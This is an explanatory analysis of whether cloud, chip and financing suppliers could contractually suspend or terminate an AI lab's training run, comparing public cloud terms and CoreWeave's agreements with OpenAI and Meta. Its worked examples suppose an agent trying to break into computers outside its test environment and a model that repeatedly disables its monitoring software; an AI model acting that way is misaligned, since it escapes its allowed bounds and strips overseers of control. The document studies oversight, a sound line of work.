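# Could cloud and chip suppliers stop an AI lab's training run?

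## Who supplies the computing power for a training run, and how could a supplier stop one?

AI labs, the companies that develop advanced AI models, do much of their work on machines they do not own. Cloud companies rent them computers, chip companies sell the processors inside, and landlords and lenders provide the buildings and the money. A lab cannot make a model without these machines, so its suppliers have power over it that is separate from any government's. It is unclear whether suppliers could stop work on a model that looks dangerous, or whether they would choose to. A model might look dangerous because it could help people carry out cyberattacks, or because the lab can no longer control it.

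A training run is the weeks or months of continuous computation in which a lab makes a model or substantially improves one. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During the run, the machines give the model a batch of text, code or practice problems, measure the error in its output, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeat with the next batch. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a rival that started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. If the trend it measured continues, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027.

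A training run needs a very large amount of computing capacity, or compute. Ordinary processors are too slow, so labs use accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic that AI requires. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022 cost $34,000 at release and that a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At that price and draw, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings, and use 100 megawatts, excluding cooling.

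The chips also have to work in step, exchanging results over very fast links, and the slowest chip sets the pace. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which took over his AI lab xAI in early 2026, ran into this problem when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to its other sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that network delays and mismatched chips hampered the attempt. The other sites were more than ten miles away, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, and Colossus 1 held several generations of Nvidia chips, so newer chips elsewhere would have stood idle while older ones caught up. A lab that loses its cluster therefore cannot easily replace it with whatever machines are free in different places.

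Few labs can afford to build at this scale. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that put the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only the run's share of hardware and energy. The site that hosts such a run costs far more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading clusters had been growing by a factor of 1.9 a year. Chips also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. A lab that rents avoids the initial outlay and leaves the owner with some of the risk that the chips will become obsolete.

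OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Newer labs also rent. Reflection AI will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). Google is both the lab and the cloud provider, so no outside cloud could cut off its runs.

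*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI development. Because chips are physical objects, an outsider can detect a large cluster, measure it and exclude a user from it, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread. The paper mainly considers control by regulators, with cloud companies checking and enforcing public rules. A supplier that acts on its own judgement uses the same means of control without a statute to back it.

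### The kinds of supplier

Nvidia is the dominant chip seller. Epoch AI estimates that its chips accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. Buyers want more chips than they can get, so Nvidia's choice of customers matters. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a scheme of revenue sharing and credit support for AI clouds, which opens Nvidia's GPUs to startups that could not previously afford them. When a cloud company buys the chips and rents them out, the chip seller may have no contract with the lab that uses them.

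The hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, provide a larger service than the chip sellers. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity, which Anthropic expects to come online from 2027. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the lab's stock-market prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. The prospectus lists as a risk that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

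A GPU cloud, or neocloud, has a narrower business, renting out AI chips. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that one neocloud, TensorWave, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years. That is about a quarter of the total capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Some labs rent spare machines to competitors. After its trouble with Colossus 1, SpaceX rented Anthropic the whole site and part of its successor, Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX kept training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, according to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies. A supplier that competes with its customer gains commercially when the customer's next model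 is late, which would make any safety reason it gave for stopping a training run harder to believe.

Landlords and financiers are the least visible suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the arrangements behind Lake Mariner, one of the sites under development for Anthropic. The developer TeraWulf sponsors the project companies that own the buildings, and investors have lent those companies $3.2 billion. A cloud company, Fluidstack, leases the finished space for an initial ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Fluidstack would presumably still owe TeraWulf rent if it turned Anthropic away. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the rent and take over the lease. Separately, lenders led by funds that Apollo manages have committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The racks are collateral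 that these lenders can look to if payments stop, regardless of what the machines were computing.

### The ways of applying pressure

A supplier has six main ways to pressure a customer, and they differ most in whether they can affect a training run already under way.

| Act | Run already under way | Next run |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell chips or capacity | No effect, unless the lab needs the extra machines to finish | Blocks or shrinks it |
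| Deliver late | Same as a refusal to sell | Delays it |
| Decline to renew a fixed term | Stops it only if the term ends first | Removes the machines |
| Suspend: stop service for a time while the contract stays in force | Stops it at once | Delays it if the suspension lasts |
| Terminate: end the contract, either because the customer broke it or on notice without a reason | Stops it when the notice runs out | Removes the machines |
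| Attach conditions to further service | Works only if the supplier could otherwise suspend or terminate | Works at any new sale or renewal |

A notice period can make a right to terminate much less useful. The prospectus that Willison quotes allowed either SpaceX or Anthropic to end their agreements on 90 days' notice. To stop a nine-month run before it finished, SpaceX would have had to give notice within the first six months. Evidence of danger may well appear later than that, since a model generally becomes more capable as its training proceeds. The two companies have since pushed back the earliest termination dates. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, interprets Anthropic's October filing as ruling out notice before January 2027 under one agreement and before March under the other, so the earliest they could end is early April and the end of May, respectively.

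Late delivery is easier to disguise. *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice on data-centre contracts, lists unfinished facilities, future power, pending permits, construction schedules and specialised equipment among the contingencies that parties should provide for. Because delays have so many innocent causes, a supplier could deliver late on purpose without giving its real reason, but the lab then wouldn't know what to change. Attaching conditions avoids that problem because it gives the lab a way to comply. For example, the lab could keep its machines if it let an outside body test the half-trained model. In the middle of a contract, though, the force of a condition depends on the supplier's right to suspend or terminate service.

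### Checkpoints

Even an immediate suspension does not destroy the model. Machines in large clusters fail often, so labs save the state of a run at regular intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, holds the model's current parameters, the running averages that the training method keeps for each parameter, and a record of how much of the data the run has processed. The lab can resume the run by loading the latest checkpoint onto a working cluster, and it loses only the computation done since that save.

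The hard part of moving a training run is finding another cluster. It has to be large enough and available during a shortage, and the lab's software has to run well on its chips. Moving the files is easier. Under a common training method, a checkpoint holds about twelve bytes per parameter, four for the parameter's value and four for each of two running averages. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has a checkpoint of about 12 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry in 16 minutes.

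Large labs are better placed than small ones to replace lost computing power. The final training run uses only part of a lab's research compute, and Epoch AI counts it separately from the rest when it analyses labs' spending. A lab whose run was interrupted could pause experiments, or serve its customers more slowly, and use those machines to continue the run. Forlini reports that Anthropic has also spent years on software that distributes its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A startup with one cloud supplier and one type of chip might wait months for a replacement.

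The effect of a cut-off also depends heavily on where the checkpoint is stored. If the only copy is in storage that the supplier has locked, the lab loses the machines and can't get the model back until the supplier releases the data. Any lab that takes the risk of a cut-off seriously will keep a copy elsewhere, and the supplier can then count on little more than delaying the run.

### Founder-controlled labs

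In most companies, the board can dismiss a reckless chief executive, and shareholders can replace a passive board. At a founder-controlled lab, the founders hold enough votes that neither can easily overrule them. Employees can object or resign, but the founders can replace them. Apart from a government, a supplier may be the only party that can stop a training run against the founders' wishes, because they cannot dismiss or outvote it and the run depends on its machines throughout.

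Even when founders hold most of a lab's votes, other people may be able to refuse them, at least on paper. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company of its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, but a trust of financially disinterested trustees elects the majority of the board. The case for relying on suppliers to stop a training run is stronger at labs without such a body.

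Suppliers have less power to stop a training run when the founder's company owns its data centres. SpaceX did not need a cloud provider to train Grok 5, and a company in that position has to worry only about its chip suppliers, power suppliers and lenders. A supplier also may not judge the danger better than the founder does, particularly if the supplier is a competitor.

### Four conditions for an effective stop

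Whether a supplier could and would stop a dangerous run depends on four conditions. One is that the supplier has a right to stop service, because a supplier that breaks its contract risks a claim for damages and possibly a court order to restore access to the machines.

A provider also needs to know that a run is dangerous. Heim and colleagues judged that billing records and basic technical data probably allow a provider to recognise a large training run and estimate its size. They also found that a provider could not verify what data a lab was using, or whether the lab had run a particular safety test, without access to the lab's code and data. A provider may therefore know that a run is very large without knowing whether it is dangerous.

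The third condition is a motive that outweighs the lost revenue. Commercial motives are easy to find. For example, Musk has said that SpaceX might need its capacity back if compute became extremely tight, 凤凰网科技 reports. A supplier acting on safety concerns would have to consider them more important than the rent.

Finally, the lab must be unable to resume the run quickly by loading its last checkpoint onto another supplier's machines. This condition tends to conflict with the third, because the supplier whose withdrawal would hurt a lab most is usually the one that provides the largest share of its compute, and it would also lose the most income by withdrawing. A minor supplier can afford to refuse, but the lab can probably manage without it.

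## What do the published terms of cloud providers allow them to do?

A start-up that rents accelerators through a cloud provider's website accepts the provider's standard contract, usually by clicking a button. The contract's terms of service cover payment, suspension, termination and liability, and its acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses. Larger customers often negotiate their own agreements, but a lab in its first year may not spend enough to do so. Google Cloud's online terms do not apply if a customer has signed an offline version for the same services.

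Under their standard terms, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Google Cloud can end an AI lab's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. To stop a training run the same day, they need one of the grounds listed in the contract, and neither company's acceptable-use policy mentions training a dangerous model. The policies of CoreWeave and Nebius, two GPU clouds, don't mention it either, but they have broader wording about harm.

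### Suspension and termination

AWS's customer agreement, revised in June 2026, allows it to suspend service as soon as it gives notice if it "reasonably" determines that one of several grounds applies. These include that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, could damage AWS's systems, or could expose someone to legal liability. Fraud, unpaid bills, insolvency and material breach of the agreement also count. Because several of these grounds concern what could happen, AWS does not have to show that any harm has happened.

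When a customer breaks Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy, Google normally asks the customer to correct the violation and may suspend service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, an automated summary by a service that tracks companies' contracts, gives the same period for the October 2026 version. Google can suspend service immediately if it reasonably believes that it must do so to protect its own systems, its other customers or their users. That list does not include the general public, whereas AWS can act on a security risk to anyone. Google can also suspend service immediately if a customer breaches a separate list of restrictions, which includes a ban on "High Risk Activities".

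The GPU clouds keep more discretion. CoreWeave's 2021 *Acceptable Use Policy* lets the company suspend or terminate service without notice if it decides in good faith that a customer has violated the policy, even unintentionally. Its *Terms of Service* extend these powers to reserved capacity, the machines set aside for one customer for a fixed term. If the customer materially violates the terms, CoreWeave may suspend the customer's access to the machines immediately and cancel the order from the end of that month. Nebius' *Acceptable Use Policy*, published in March 2025, lets the company suspend a customer without prior notice and also delete the customer's content.

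| Provider | Broadest wording on harm | Who decides | Notice before suspension for misuse | Termination without a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A "security risk" to any third party | AWS, if its judgement is reasonable | None beyond the notice of suspension | 30 days |
| Google Cloud | Activities likely to lead to death, injury or damage | Google, which needs a reasonable belief for some grounds | 24 hours for the acceptable-use policy, none for high-risk activities | 30 days |
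| CoreWeave | Activities "harmful to others" | CoreWeave, in good faith | None | No such right in the public terms |
| Nebius | Activities that "may be harmful" to third parties | Not specified for harmful activity | None | Outside the policy, which forms part of a separate services agreement |

The 30-day right is the most useful one for a provider with safety concerns, because the provider doesn't have to prove danger. Google's version is taken from its mid-2025 terms, and Google Cloud's log of changes through mid-2026 shows no change to it. A month's notice would cut short any run with more than a month left, but the lab could keep training during that month, which is long enough to finish a three-week run.

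CoreWeave's public terms have no equivalent. They do describe the customer's licence to use the platform as revocable, and CoreWeave might argue that this lets it withdraw service whenever it likes. But the same document sets out specific grounds for cancelling a fixed-term order, which would weaken that argument.

Termination for cause, which means ending the contract because the customer broke it, is usually slower than suspension. AWS and Google generally give customers 30 days to fix a breach. AWS can skip that period if it has grounds for suspension and the problem cannot be fixed. Google adopted a similar rule in 2026 and may now terminate at once if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach is "incapable of being cured", according to a comparison of the June and September versions of its terms (ConductAtlas, 2026). A provider would struggle to argue that a training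 run is such a breach, because the lab can pause it.

Two other grounds for termination by AWS depend on third parties. AWS may terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so an official could prompt a cut-off without a formal order. It may also terminate if it loses its relationship with a partner whose technology it uses to provide the service. A chip company that stopped working with AWS could therefore affect a lab it had no contract with.

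The terms also affect whether a lab can reach its checkpoints after a cut-off. An AWS suspension can cover every service, including storage. If AWS terminates without cause, it keeps the customer's data for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it after paying its bills. It makes no such promise when it terminates for cause. Nebius also has the right to delete content, so a start-up that kept its only checkpoints there could lose the whole run, although deleting them would be an extreme response to an unproven danger.

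A mistaken suspension would probably cost the provider little. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits, the value of the customer's data or the unavailability of its services, and limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the relevant services over the previous 12 months. Google and CoreWeave also limit damages to a year's payments. But Google's terms allow either side to seek a court order, and for a start-up in the middle of a run, getting the machines back could be worth more than compensation.

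### Does any clause cover the training of a dangerous model?

Acceptable-use policies mostly forbid customers from using the provider's machines to harm people. Harm from a training run usually comes later, from what the finished model does or what someone does with it, possibly on another company's machines. A lab can therefore create a serious danger without doing anything these policies forbid.

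The gap is clearest at AWS. Its acceptable-use policy, unchanged since July 2021, has six short prohibitions, covering crime and fraud, violation of others' rights, child abuse, attacks on computer systems, spam, and violence or "other serious harm". The last applies only to a customer who threatens, incites, promotes or actively encourages the harm. A lab that trains a model carelessly does none of these things. Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy also focuses on illegal, deceptive and disruptive conduct. Fluidstack is the cloud company that supplies Anthropic at Lake Mariner, and its *Acceptable Use* policy begins by prohibiting unlawful purposes, fraud and money laundering.

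Google's ban on high-risk activities comes closer. Google Cloud defines these as activities in which one could reasonably expect the use or failure of its services to kill or injure people, or to damage property or the environment. Its examples are nuclear facilities, air traffic control, life support and weaponry. Most of these are systems that would endanger people if a cloud service broke down, which suggests that Google wrote the clause mainly to avoid responsibility for outages. But the definition also covers use, and the examples include the creation of weaponry. The ban would therefore probably cover a lab that deliberately trained a model to design weapons, but probably not one that trained a general model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, because few people would say they expect something that has a 5% chance of happening.

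CoreWeave and Nebius set a lower threshold. CoreWeave forbids activities that are "harmful to others" and content that creates a risk to public safety, and says its list is not exhaustive. Nebius forbids any activity that "may be harmful" to third parties. Read literally, those words would cover a great deal of AI research and much ordinary business. But courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples around it, which here are mostly scams, phishing, pornography and threats. Courts also tend to resolve doubts against the company that wrote the contract. A start-up could argue on both grounds that the wording does not cover model training.

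The terms cover dangerous hacking abilities better than other dangers, because cloud companies have long dealt with customers who attack computers. CoreWeave's policy bars customers from conducting security or malware research on its services without prior written consent. A lab that tests whether its half-trained model can break into computers is arguably doing such research, even if the test is a responsible precaution. Nebius forbids creating material that "facilitates" malware, and a model that writes working malware on request might count as such material. Neither policy has a rule as specific about models that could help make a pathogen, or models that their developers can no longer control.

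Google's AI rules mainly cover situations other than training runs. Google uses automated tools to detect abuse of its own generative AI services and may log customers' prompts when the tools find something. Its acceptable-use policy also covers customers' use of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and according to ConductAtlas, Google extended its ban on high-risk activities to agents in October 2026. The ban could affect a lab that trains an agent by letting it practise on real systems, but it applies to what the agent does, not how capable the agent becomes.

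The general terms of AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave do not forbid customers from building models that compete with the provider's own. In June 2023, Google Cloud added separate use restrictions for its AI and machine-learning services. A start-up that rents only accelerators and runs its own software on them relies less on those services than a customer that builds on Google's models.

Providers can restrict specific types of computation. Google and CoreWeave forbid cryptocurrency mining without written approval, and Nebius forbids it altogether, even when it harms no one. They could restrict large training runs in the same way. AWS can change its agreement and policies by posting a new version, which takes effect immediately. CoreWeave can amend its terms without notice, while material changes to Google's generally take effect after 30 days. A provider could therefore ban unsafe training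 by its smaller customers within a month.

These terms do not require a provider to act. CoreWeave's policy disclaims any duty to enforce it at a particular time, and Nebius assumes no obligation to investigate violations.

### Start-up credits

Many new companies pay for part of their computing with cloud credits, which are prepaid or donated cloud use. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* deal most directly with withdrawing credits. If a customer violates the terms, for example through abuse, illegal conduct or unauthorised transfer of credits, CoreWeave can revoke prepaid rendering credits, which are used to produce computer graphics, or make them expire early. Credits bought in bulk fall under the same rule as reserved machines, so CoreWeave can suspend their use immediately for a material violation and then cancel the order.

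The customer gets a refund in that case, but it may be small. CoreWeave starts with the unused share of the price and deducts a charge for the months already used at its on-demand rate, which is normally higher than the reserved rate. For example, if a start-up paid $12 million for a year of reserved capacity and CoreWeave cancelled the order after four months, the unused eight months would be worth $8 million. If the on-demand rate were twice the reserved rate, the first four months would cost $8 million instead of $4 million. It is unclear from the clause whether CoreWeave would credit the $4 million already paid for those months. The refund would be $4 million if it did and nothing if it did not.

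AWS and Google can put pressure on a start-up by removing its access to their services, which their general terms allow. The start-up then can't spend its donated credits, so neither company needs a special power to revoke them. In October 2025 Google Cloud also gave itself the right to revoke "previously-extended credit", but the clause is in a section on payment disputes and refunds, so it probably refers to permission to pay later and not to start-up grants.

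Free or experimental services offer customers even less protection. CoreWeave applies its acceptable-use policy to trial access as well. Google Cloud can suspend or discontinue preview products at any time without notice, even if a lab's training run depends on them. Donated computing can also weaken a start-up's claim for damages. AWS limits its liability based on what the customer has paid, which may be very little for a company that has relied on credits. Google Cloud limits its liability for free services to $5,000, although its terms leave open whether computing bought with donated credits counts as free.

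### An example of a run that staff call unsafe

Suppose a start-up has rented 1,000 accelerators on standard terms for a 13-week run to train an agent to find flaws in software. In week five, the start-up's safety staff send the founders a memo saying that the run is unsafe and should stop, because the agent has twice tried to break into computers outside its test environment. The founders continue the run, and an employee sends the memo to the cloud provider.

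AWS would have a strong case for immediate suspension. Its best ground would be the security risk to third parties, and it could cite a warning from the start-up's own experts as evidence that its judgement was reasonable. The founders could reply that both attempts failed, but the clause requires only a risk.

CoreWeave and Nebius would have strong cases too. CoreWeave bans attempts to probe other systems without permission, and Nebius bans hacking attempts on any network. CoreWeave also requires customers to report suspected violations, so the founders' silence about the memo would be a further breach.

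Google's options would depend on which computers the agent had tried to enter. If they belonged to Google or its customers, Google could suspend service at once to protect them. If they were elsewhere on the internet, Google would probably have to treat the attempts as illegal activity under its acceptable-use policy and give the start-up 24 hours to correct the problem. The start-up might use that time to isolate the agent better. Google would then find it harder to justify a suspension, even though the training run that worried the staff was still going.

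The providers would also want to check the memo, which might be mistaken or malicious. Google may review a customer's data when investigating a possible violation of its acceptable-use policy. CoreWeave may read information when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect public safety, and Nebius may copy the memory of a customer's virtual machines after a violation. AWS's policy allows it to investigate suspected violations, but its customer agreement bars it from accessing customers' content except as necessary to run the service or comply with the law.

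The case for immediate suspension is much weaker if the agent has stayed inside its test environment and the memo instead warns that the finished model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. AWS would have to argue that "security risk" includes risks from biology, or that someone might eventually face legal liability. Google would have to show that it could reasonably expect the run to lead to death or injury, when the staff had said only that it might. CoreWeave could rely on its ban on content that creates a risk to public safety, if a set of model parameters counts as content. Nebius's "may be harmful" fits best, although the start-up could still argue for a narrower reading because the phrase appears alongside fraud and pornography.

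AWS or Google would have a stronger contractual position if it simply gave 30 days' notice. The start-up would lose its machines in about week nine, with roughly four weeks of the run left. By then it would have had a month to copy its latest checkpoint and look for another 1,000 accelerators.

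## What rights to suspend or terminate survive in the contracts of the largest labs?

Few of the largest labs' contracts with their suppliers are public. The most informative is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the companies signed in May 2025 and CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator. Under it, CoreWeave cannot cut OpenAI off for breaking the law or the acceptable-use policy. It can suspend service if OpenAI doesn't pay its bills, or if a court or a regulator with authority over CoreWeave requires it. CoreWeave's contract with Meta, signed 17 months earlier, gives CoreWeave more freedom to act.

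CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI covers bare metal, meaning rented machines on which OpenAI runs all the software. The agreement sets the general rules, while separate order forms set the quantity, price and length of each purchase. In March 2025, the two companies announced a five-year deal worth nearly $12 billion, which reportedly also gave OpenAI a sizeable stake in CoreWeave. Fortune reported in May that OpenAI would pay CoreWeave up to $4 billion through 2029 for extra capacity.

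### When can CoreWeave suspend service to OpenAI?

Section 2(d) bars CoreWeave from suspending OpenAI's access for any reason that the agreement does not list. The listed reasons are:

- a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires CoreWeave to suspend service
- a legally binding demand from a regulator that has oversight authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates
- planned outages, such as maintenance, that both companies have agreed on
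- force majeure, which means an unforeseeable event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a war or a power failure
- unpaid bills, under section 11(a), if OpenAI does not dispute them in good faith and has not paid by the end of a notice period
- a request from OpenAI itself, under the agreement's security standards

Section 2(d) does not list danger to the public or a threat to CoreWeave's own network as grounds for suspension, although standard cloud terms usually allow suspension for a threat to the provider's network. If OpenAI's model broke into CoreWeave's systems and obtained confidential information, section 4(h) would require CoreWeave to take "all appropriate steps to minimize harm", in consultation with OpenAI. CoreWeave could argue that disconnecting the machines was one of those steps, but OpenAI could reply that section 2(d) rules out suspension on any ground it does not list.

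The exception for OpenAI's own requests could matter in a dispute inside the lab. If OpenAI's board or security staff had authority to make such a request, CoreWeave could stop the machines even if the chief executive objected. The security standards presumably set out who has that authority, but they are not public.

CoreWeave can't get the same result quietly by slowing the machines down. Section 2(b) bars it from changing the technical specifications without OpenAI's written consent, and section 12(a) requires at least five business days' notice of planned maintenance and 24 hours' notice of critical maintenance.

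### What happens if OpenAI breaks the rules?

Section 3(a) requires OpenAI to follow the acceptable-use policy, but the policy has less force than most of the contract's other documents. The contract lists material violations of an order form, the maintenance policy, the technical documentation and the agreements on personal and health data as material breaches, which can lead to termination, but it does not list violations of the acceptable-use policy.

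Section 9(c) goes further and bars CoreWeave from terminating the agreement or an order form over unlawful use or policy violations by OpenAI or its users. CoreWeave's sole remedy is an indemnity, which is OpenAI's promise to cover its losses when someone else brings a claim against it. OpenAI would pay for CoreWeave's lawyers, any damages a court finally awards, and any settlement OpenAI has approved.

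This indemnity does little about a dangerous training run, because it applies only after someone brings a claim against CoreWeave, and a model still in training may not yet have injured anyone who could bring one. Section 8(a) exempts the indemnity from the agreement's limit on liability, so it could still become expensive for OpenAI, which gives OpenAI a financial reason to avoid unlawful use. But OpenAI cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a claim far larger than its assets deters it less than the size of the harm would suggest.

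CoreWeave might try to get around section 9(c), which preserves both companies' other rights to terminate, by relying on section 7(a). In that section, OpenAI continuously warrants that its performance of the agreement will not violate the law. If a run were illegal, CoreWeave could claim that it was terminating because the warranty was false, not because of the use. A court would probably reject this argument, because almost any unlawful use would make the warranty false and so leave the ban on termination with no effect. The argument would not help if the run were dangerous but legal.

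### How would a lawful termination work?

CoreWeave can terminate if OpenAI enters insolvency proceedings. It can also terminate if OpenAI commits another kind of material breach, such as violating an order form, and does not fix it within a number of days that CoreWeave has redacted. The period is longer if OpenAI has started fixing the breach, continues to use its best efforts, and can finish within a further limit, which is also redacted. The public text contains no right to terminate for convenience, whereas the standard terms of AWS and Google Cloud have 30-day clauses that allow it.

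Even after a valid termination, Section 10 requires CoreWeave to keep providing the service for a further period, while OpenAI keeps paying, and to give at least two weeks' notice before that period ends. CoreWeave has redacted the period's minimum and maximum lengths. A training run with a few weeks left might therefore finish before CoreWeave could lawfully switch off the service. If CoreWeave terminated because OpenAI hadn't paid, it would still have to continue the service, subject to a condition it has also redacted.

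### What can CoreWeave look at, and whom can it tell?

The contract also makes it hard for CoreWeave to confirm that a run is dangerous. Section 4(a) bars it from accessing, using or disclosing anything that OpenAI stores or creates on the machines, which would include checkpoints, unless a law or binding demand requires it. Under section 4(d), CoreWeave has no right to assess that data for information subject to specific legal requirements. Section 4(i) lets it collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates, security events and the share of capacity in use, and these must not reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information.

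Warning outsiders would be risky too. Under Section 6, CoreWeave may give a government confidential information, including what it learns through inspection or observation, only in response to an order or where the law requires it. The liability limit does not apply to breaches of confidentiality, so a voluntary tip to a regulator could expose CoreWeave to a very large claim. A court might refuse to enforce the clause against a company that reported a crime or an imminent threat to life, but CoreWeave could not be sure of that when making the report.

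OpenAI can do some things that smaller customers cannot do without CoreWeave's consent. Section 4(b) lets OpenAI conduct security or malware research on CoreWeave's systems if it takes reasonable precautions and shares its test results with CoreWeave. Section 3(b) leaves it to OpenAI to suspend any of its own users who break the rules.

### Redactions and missing documents

CoreWeave redacted the cure periods, the liability limits and the full list of claims that OpenAI's indemnity covers. Only references in other sections show that the indemnity applies to unlawful use. CoreWeave filed only the titles of the six exhibits, which include the service levels, the security standards and the acceptable-use policy. The order forms are also missing from the filing.

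These gaps matter because the missing documents take precedence over the main text. Under section 13(e), an order form prevails over everything else, and an exhibit prevails over the body of the agreement. An order form for a training cluster could give CoreWeave a right to suspend service on safety grounds, or remove an existing right.

The acceptable-use policy is one of these exhibits. If OpenAI's version, like the public one, lets CoreWeave suspend service without notice, CoreWeave could argue that the exhibit overrides section 2(d). OpenAI would have a good answer, because section 9(c) applies "notwithstanding anything" to the contrary in the agreement, and the agreement includes its exhibits. OpenAI's version is the one attached when the companies signed, so CoreWeave cannot add a ban on unsafe training by posting a new policy online.

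CoreWeave and OpenAI have at least one other agreement. A CoreWeave loan document in Boardroom Alpha's collection refers to a master services agreement with OpenAI dated 7 March 2025, and to a later amendment. More than one set of terms may therefore apply to the machines OpenAI rents from CoreWeave.

### The contract with Meta

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023, although CoreWeave filed it only in 2025.

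| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension to protect CoreWeave's network | Not listed | Allowed, at CoreWeave's sole discretion |
| Violation of the acceptable-use policy | Indemnity only, no termination | A breach, which can lead to termination if it is material and Meta does not fix it |
| Service after CoreWeave terminates | Continues for a redacted period | No such duty in the public text |
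| Payment after CoreWeave terminates | Partly redacted | All remaining fees, less what CoreWeave earns from reusing the machines |
| Statistics | Only on CoreWeave's own performance | CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use of the service |
| Version of the acceptable-use policy | The one attached at signing | Probably the current one on CoreWeave's website |

If a Meta model attacked CoreWeave's network, CoreWeave could suspend service immediately without liability. Section 3(d) would also let it access information to investigate a credible risk to its systems and disclose that information to a government body. These powers do not cover a model that threatens only other people.

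For that kind of danger, CoreWeave would have to rely on termination. The contract refers to the policy on CoreWeave's website, which bans activities "harmful to others", and section 3(c) forbids Meta from putting "injurious" materials through the service. CoreWeave could argue that a dangerous training run breaks both rules. It would then have to show that the breach was material and give Meta time to fix it (the number of days is redacted), so Meta could continue the run while the two companies argued.

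CoreWeave might lose little money by terminating. For example, if Meta still owed $1 billion under its orders and CoreWeave rented the same machines to someone else for $700 million, Meta would have to pay the remaining $300 million. CoreWeave would receive the full $1 billion, assuming a court agreed with its reason for terminating.

CoreWeave would also face less risk if it wrongfully cut off Meta than if it did so to OpenAI. The Meta contract limits CoreWeave's liability and excludes lost profits and business interruption, although part of the clause on exceptions is redacted. The OpenAI contract also limits liability and excludes lost revenue, but neither protection applies in cases of "willful misconduct". If CoreWeave deliberately cut OpenAI off without the right to do so, OpenAI could therefore try to claim the whole cost of the delay.

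OpenAI's bargaining power may explain part of the difference between the two contracts. CoreWeave may also have had practical reasons to keep more control in the Meta contract, because that contract is older and covers a wider range of cloud services, including some where CoreWeave runs more of the software.

### An example of a dangerous run at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI is training a model on a CoreWeave cluster and has eight weeks to go. An OpenAI engineer shows CoreWeave evidence that the model has repeatedly disabled the software that monitors it, and that OpenAI's managers have decided to continue the run anyway. OpenAI has paid its bills, and the run is legal.

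Under the public terms, CoreWeave has no right to stop the run. Evidence of danger is not a ground for suspension, and even if the run violated the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy would be the indemnity. It is not allowed to open OpenAI's files to check the engineer's account. It could raise the matter with OpenAI's management or board and encourage them to request a suspension.

CoreWeave could also refuse new orders, because the master agreement does not oblige it to accept them, but the current run would keep all its machines. To stop that run on its own, CoreWeave would have to break the contract and defend itself in court.

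If a regulator with oversight authority over CoreWeave sends it a legally binding demand to stop the run, CoreWeave may suspend service immediately without breaching the contract. It may suspend only as much service as necessary, and only for as long as the demand requires. It must tell OpenAI at once unless the law forbids it, share the information it has about the cause, and restore service as soon as it can. Section 4(a) would also let CoreWeave access OpenAI's data if its lawyers advised that the demand required this.

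A letter from an official asking for CoreWeave's help would not meet the condition, because it would not be legally binding. AWS's standard terms, by contrast, allow it to terminate on a government request alone. A binding demand from an agency with authority over AI labs but not over CoreWeave would not meet the condition either. The contract does not give any agency the power to make such a demand, so that power would have to come from a law.

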